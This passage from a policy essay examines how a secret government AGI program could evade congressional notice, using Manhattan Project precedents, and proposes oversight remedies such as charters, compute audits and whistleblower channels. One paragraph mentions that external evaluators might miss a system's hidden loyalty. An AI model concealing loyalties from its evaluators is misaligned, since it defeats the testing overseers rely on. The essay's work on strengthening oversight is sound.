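If the Pentagon ran a secret AGI project as a special access program, the 30-day notice rule would apply. A waiver could limit the details to twelve legislators, none of whom would have to understand AI. Because the notice rule covers only the start of a program, officials might instead let an existing one grow. Congress would have received notice, perhaps years earlier, of a modest effort to adapt language models for the military, and no clear rule would require a second notice when that effort became an attempt to build AGI. The annual reports would show the growth, but Congress may have let the reporting requirement lapse. If the work took place at the nuclear weapons laboratories, officials could skip the 30-day wait and tell only the committee leaders.

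Ordinary classified contracts would not require separate notice to Congress. The money might appear as cloud services in one account, advanced computing in another and site security in a third. Members of Congress could see every figure and still miss the program, as the Senate did with the satellite agency's headquarters.

Suppose the laboratories pay $95 billion themselves and the government pays $5 billion for security and early access. The public cost falls to $1.25 billion a year, about 0.1% of the defense bill. Officials would still have to notify Congress of a special access program, since that duty does not depend on cost. But they could describe the only government program as a security contract and say that the research belongs to the companies. That would not be obviously false, because the companies would own the models, employ the staff and bear most of the financial risk. Yet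 the government might be choosing what the systems worked on, and no notification law clearly requires anyone to tell Congress about that. If a committee wrote to the laboratories, Trump's recent direction to contractors would let the White House see its questions before it received any answers.

Different rules would apply to using the system. If the CIA used it to influence a foreign election, the president would need a finding. If the military used it in a sensitive cyberattack, another law would require notice to the defense committees within 48 hours. But if White House staff used it to plan how to defeat their domestic critics, none of these notification laws would apply.

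### What might have helped in 1944

In 1942 Roosevelt could start building the bomb plants with money Congress had voted for Army construction. A statutory charter would require Congress to vote on an AGI program's existence and limits before the work began. The Atomic Energy Act did this for nuclear weapons in 1946, and the government still kept the size of the stockpile secret. An AGI charter would have to cover any work the government directs, whoever pays for it, or the $95 billion version would be exempt. It should also specify who may give the system orders and ban its use in domestic politics. A charter would reveal to China that the program existed, and its supporters would have to accept that.

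Elmer Thomas had never heard of fission when Stimson briefed him. A permanent committee with cleared technical staff would address this lack of expertise more directly than briefing more leaders would. The atomic energy committee had such a staff and still grew too close to the agencies it oversaw. Congress could reduce that risk by keeping the experts in a separate office that also served other committees. The Office of Technology Assessment gave Congress scientific advice until Congress stopped funding it in 1995.

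Rayburn received no document that he could later compare with events. Repeated written reports would solve that problem, but a fixed schedule suits AI poorly, so Congress could tie the reports to events such as the start of a very large training run or the first internal use of a new model. Stix and colleagues similarly recommend that companies describe each system's abilities and safeguards in writing before using it internally, and share the description with selected agencies. Because officials can make almost anything sound routine in a summary, the committee would also need the underlying test results.

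The men who guided Engel around Oak Ridge had spent the money he was asking about. An AGI program would instead need evaluators who could test the systems themselves and auditors who reported to Congress. Stix and colleagues propose an oversight board and a monitoring team for each company. These could be useful, but both would be part of the company, much as the Military Policy Committee was part of the bomb project. External evaluators have limits too, because their tests could miss a system's hidden loyalty. Auditors might achieve more with a simpler check, comparing the computing power a laboratory owns with what its declared projects used and asking about the difference.

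People inside the bomb project who had doubts could not reach anyone outside the chain of command. In July 1945 about seventy scientists in Chicago signed a petition by Leo Szilard that asked Truman to consider the moral case against using the bomb. It went up through the Army, and Truman apparently never saw it. Intelligence employees can now legally take a complaint to Congress through an inspector general, but the complaint first passes through the head of the agency. In August 2019 the acting director of national intelligence held back a complaint about President Trump's call with the president of Ukraine. The inspector general had judged it credible and urgent, but the committees did not receive it until late September. Researchers at a private laboratory may not have even this route. They would need to know that a cleared committee existed and be protected if they went straight to it.

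Truman learned the details of the atomic bomb only after he became president, a problem that a duty to brief the vice president on every such program would address. A president might object that he alone decides whom to tell within the executive branch, and a court might agree. Congress has more control over its own successions. When control of both chambers changes in January, the new committee chairmen ought to receive within days everything their predecessors knew about secret AI work. Otherwise officials could wait out a chairman who asked difficult questions.

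Roosevelt's promise to Britain had no end date, and the unspent balances in Expediting Production carried over from year to year. If an AGI program's authority expired every year or two, officials would have to return to Congress and explain the program, even if companies were paying most of the bill. Congress already uses such deadlines for the surveillance law of 2008, which it renewed in 2012, 2018 and 2024 with serious arguments about changes. But members might renew a secret program without much thought, because shutting it down could mean abandoning a lead over China, much as refusing money in 1944 would have meant abandoning half-finished plants.

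### Leaks, delay and spies

Officials would object that telling more legislators leads to more leaks, and there is some evidence for this. Truman described Hanford's purpose in a letter to a judge in 1943. In November 1949 Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado, a member of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, said on television that American scientists were trying to build a much more powerful bomb. He was defending the program's secrecy at the time. Of the kinds of leak that a large committee makes more likely, this is the most serious, because it reveals a program's existence to everyone at once.

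Still, Johnson had no design to give away. The leak also led to a public argument about whether to build the hydrogen bomb. That argument took place before Truman announced his decision in January 1950, and many people would count it as a benefit. A small committee with its own staff would add perhaps thirty or forty people to the hundreds of researchers, guards and executives who already knew the secret.

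The objection that oversight would slow the program is weaker. In 1944 the legislators agreed to help on the day they heard about the bomb, and nothing suggests that the two briefings delayed the plants. Work can continue while officials report to Congress, and an evaluator can test one version of a system while researchers develop the next. But requiring approval before each new model could cause delays, and at the faster rate in the example from Apollo Research, even a month's wait could matter in a close race. Congress could instead require approval only for a few decisions that are hard to reverse, such as giving a system control over weapons or letting it direct its own training. It could allow exceptions in an emergency if officials notified the committee within 48 hours.

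Foreign espionage is the most serious of the three objections. Withholding information from Engel did not stop Klaus Fuchs from spying. Legislators would need to know how capable a model was, but not its weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) or the methods that produced it. Information about its capabilities would also be valuable to a hostile government. If China learned that an American system was about to pull far ahead, it might try to sabotage the data centers. The committee would have to read reports on capabilities in a secure room, and foreign intelligence services would certainly try to recruit its staff.

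Evaluators would be a bigger danger to secrecy than legislators because they would have to work with the system directly. They could do that work at the laboratory, on its machines, without removing anything. An evaluator determined to betray the program might still learn a great deal, but the program would run the same risk with every researcher it hired.
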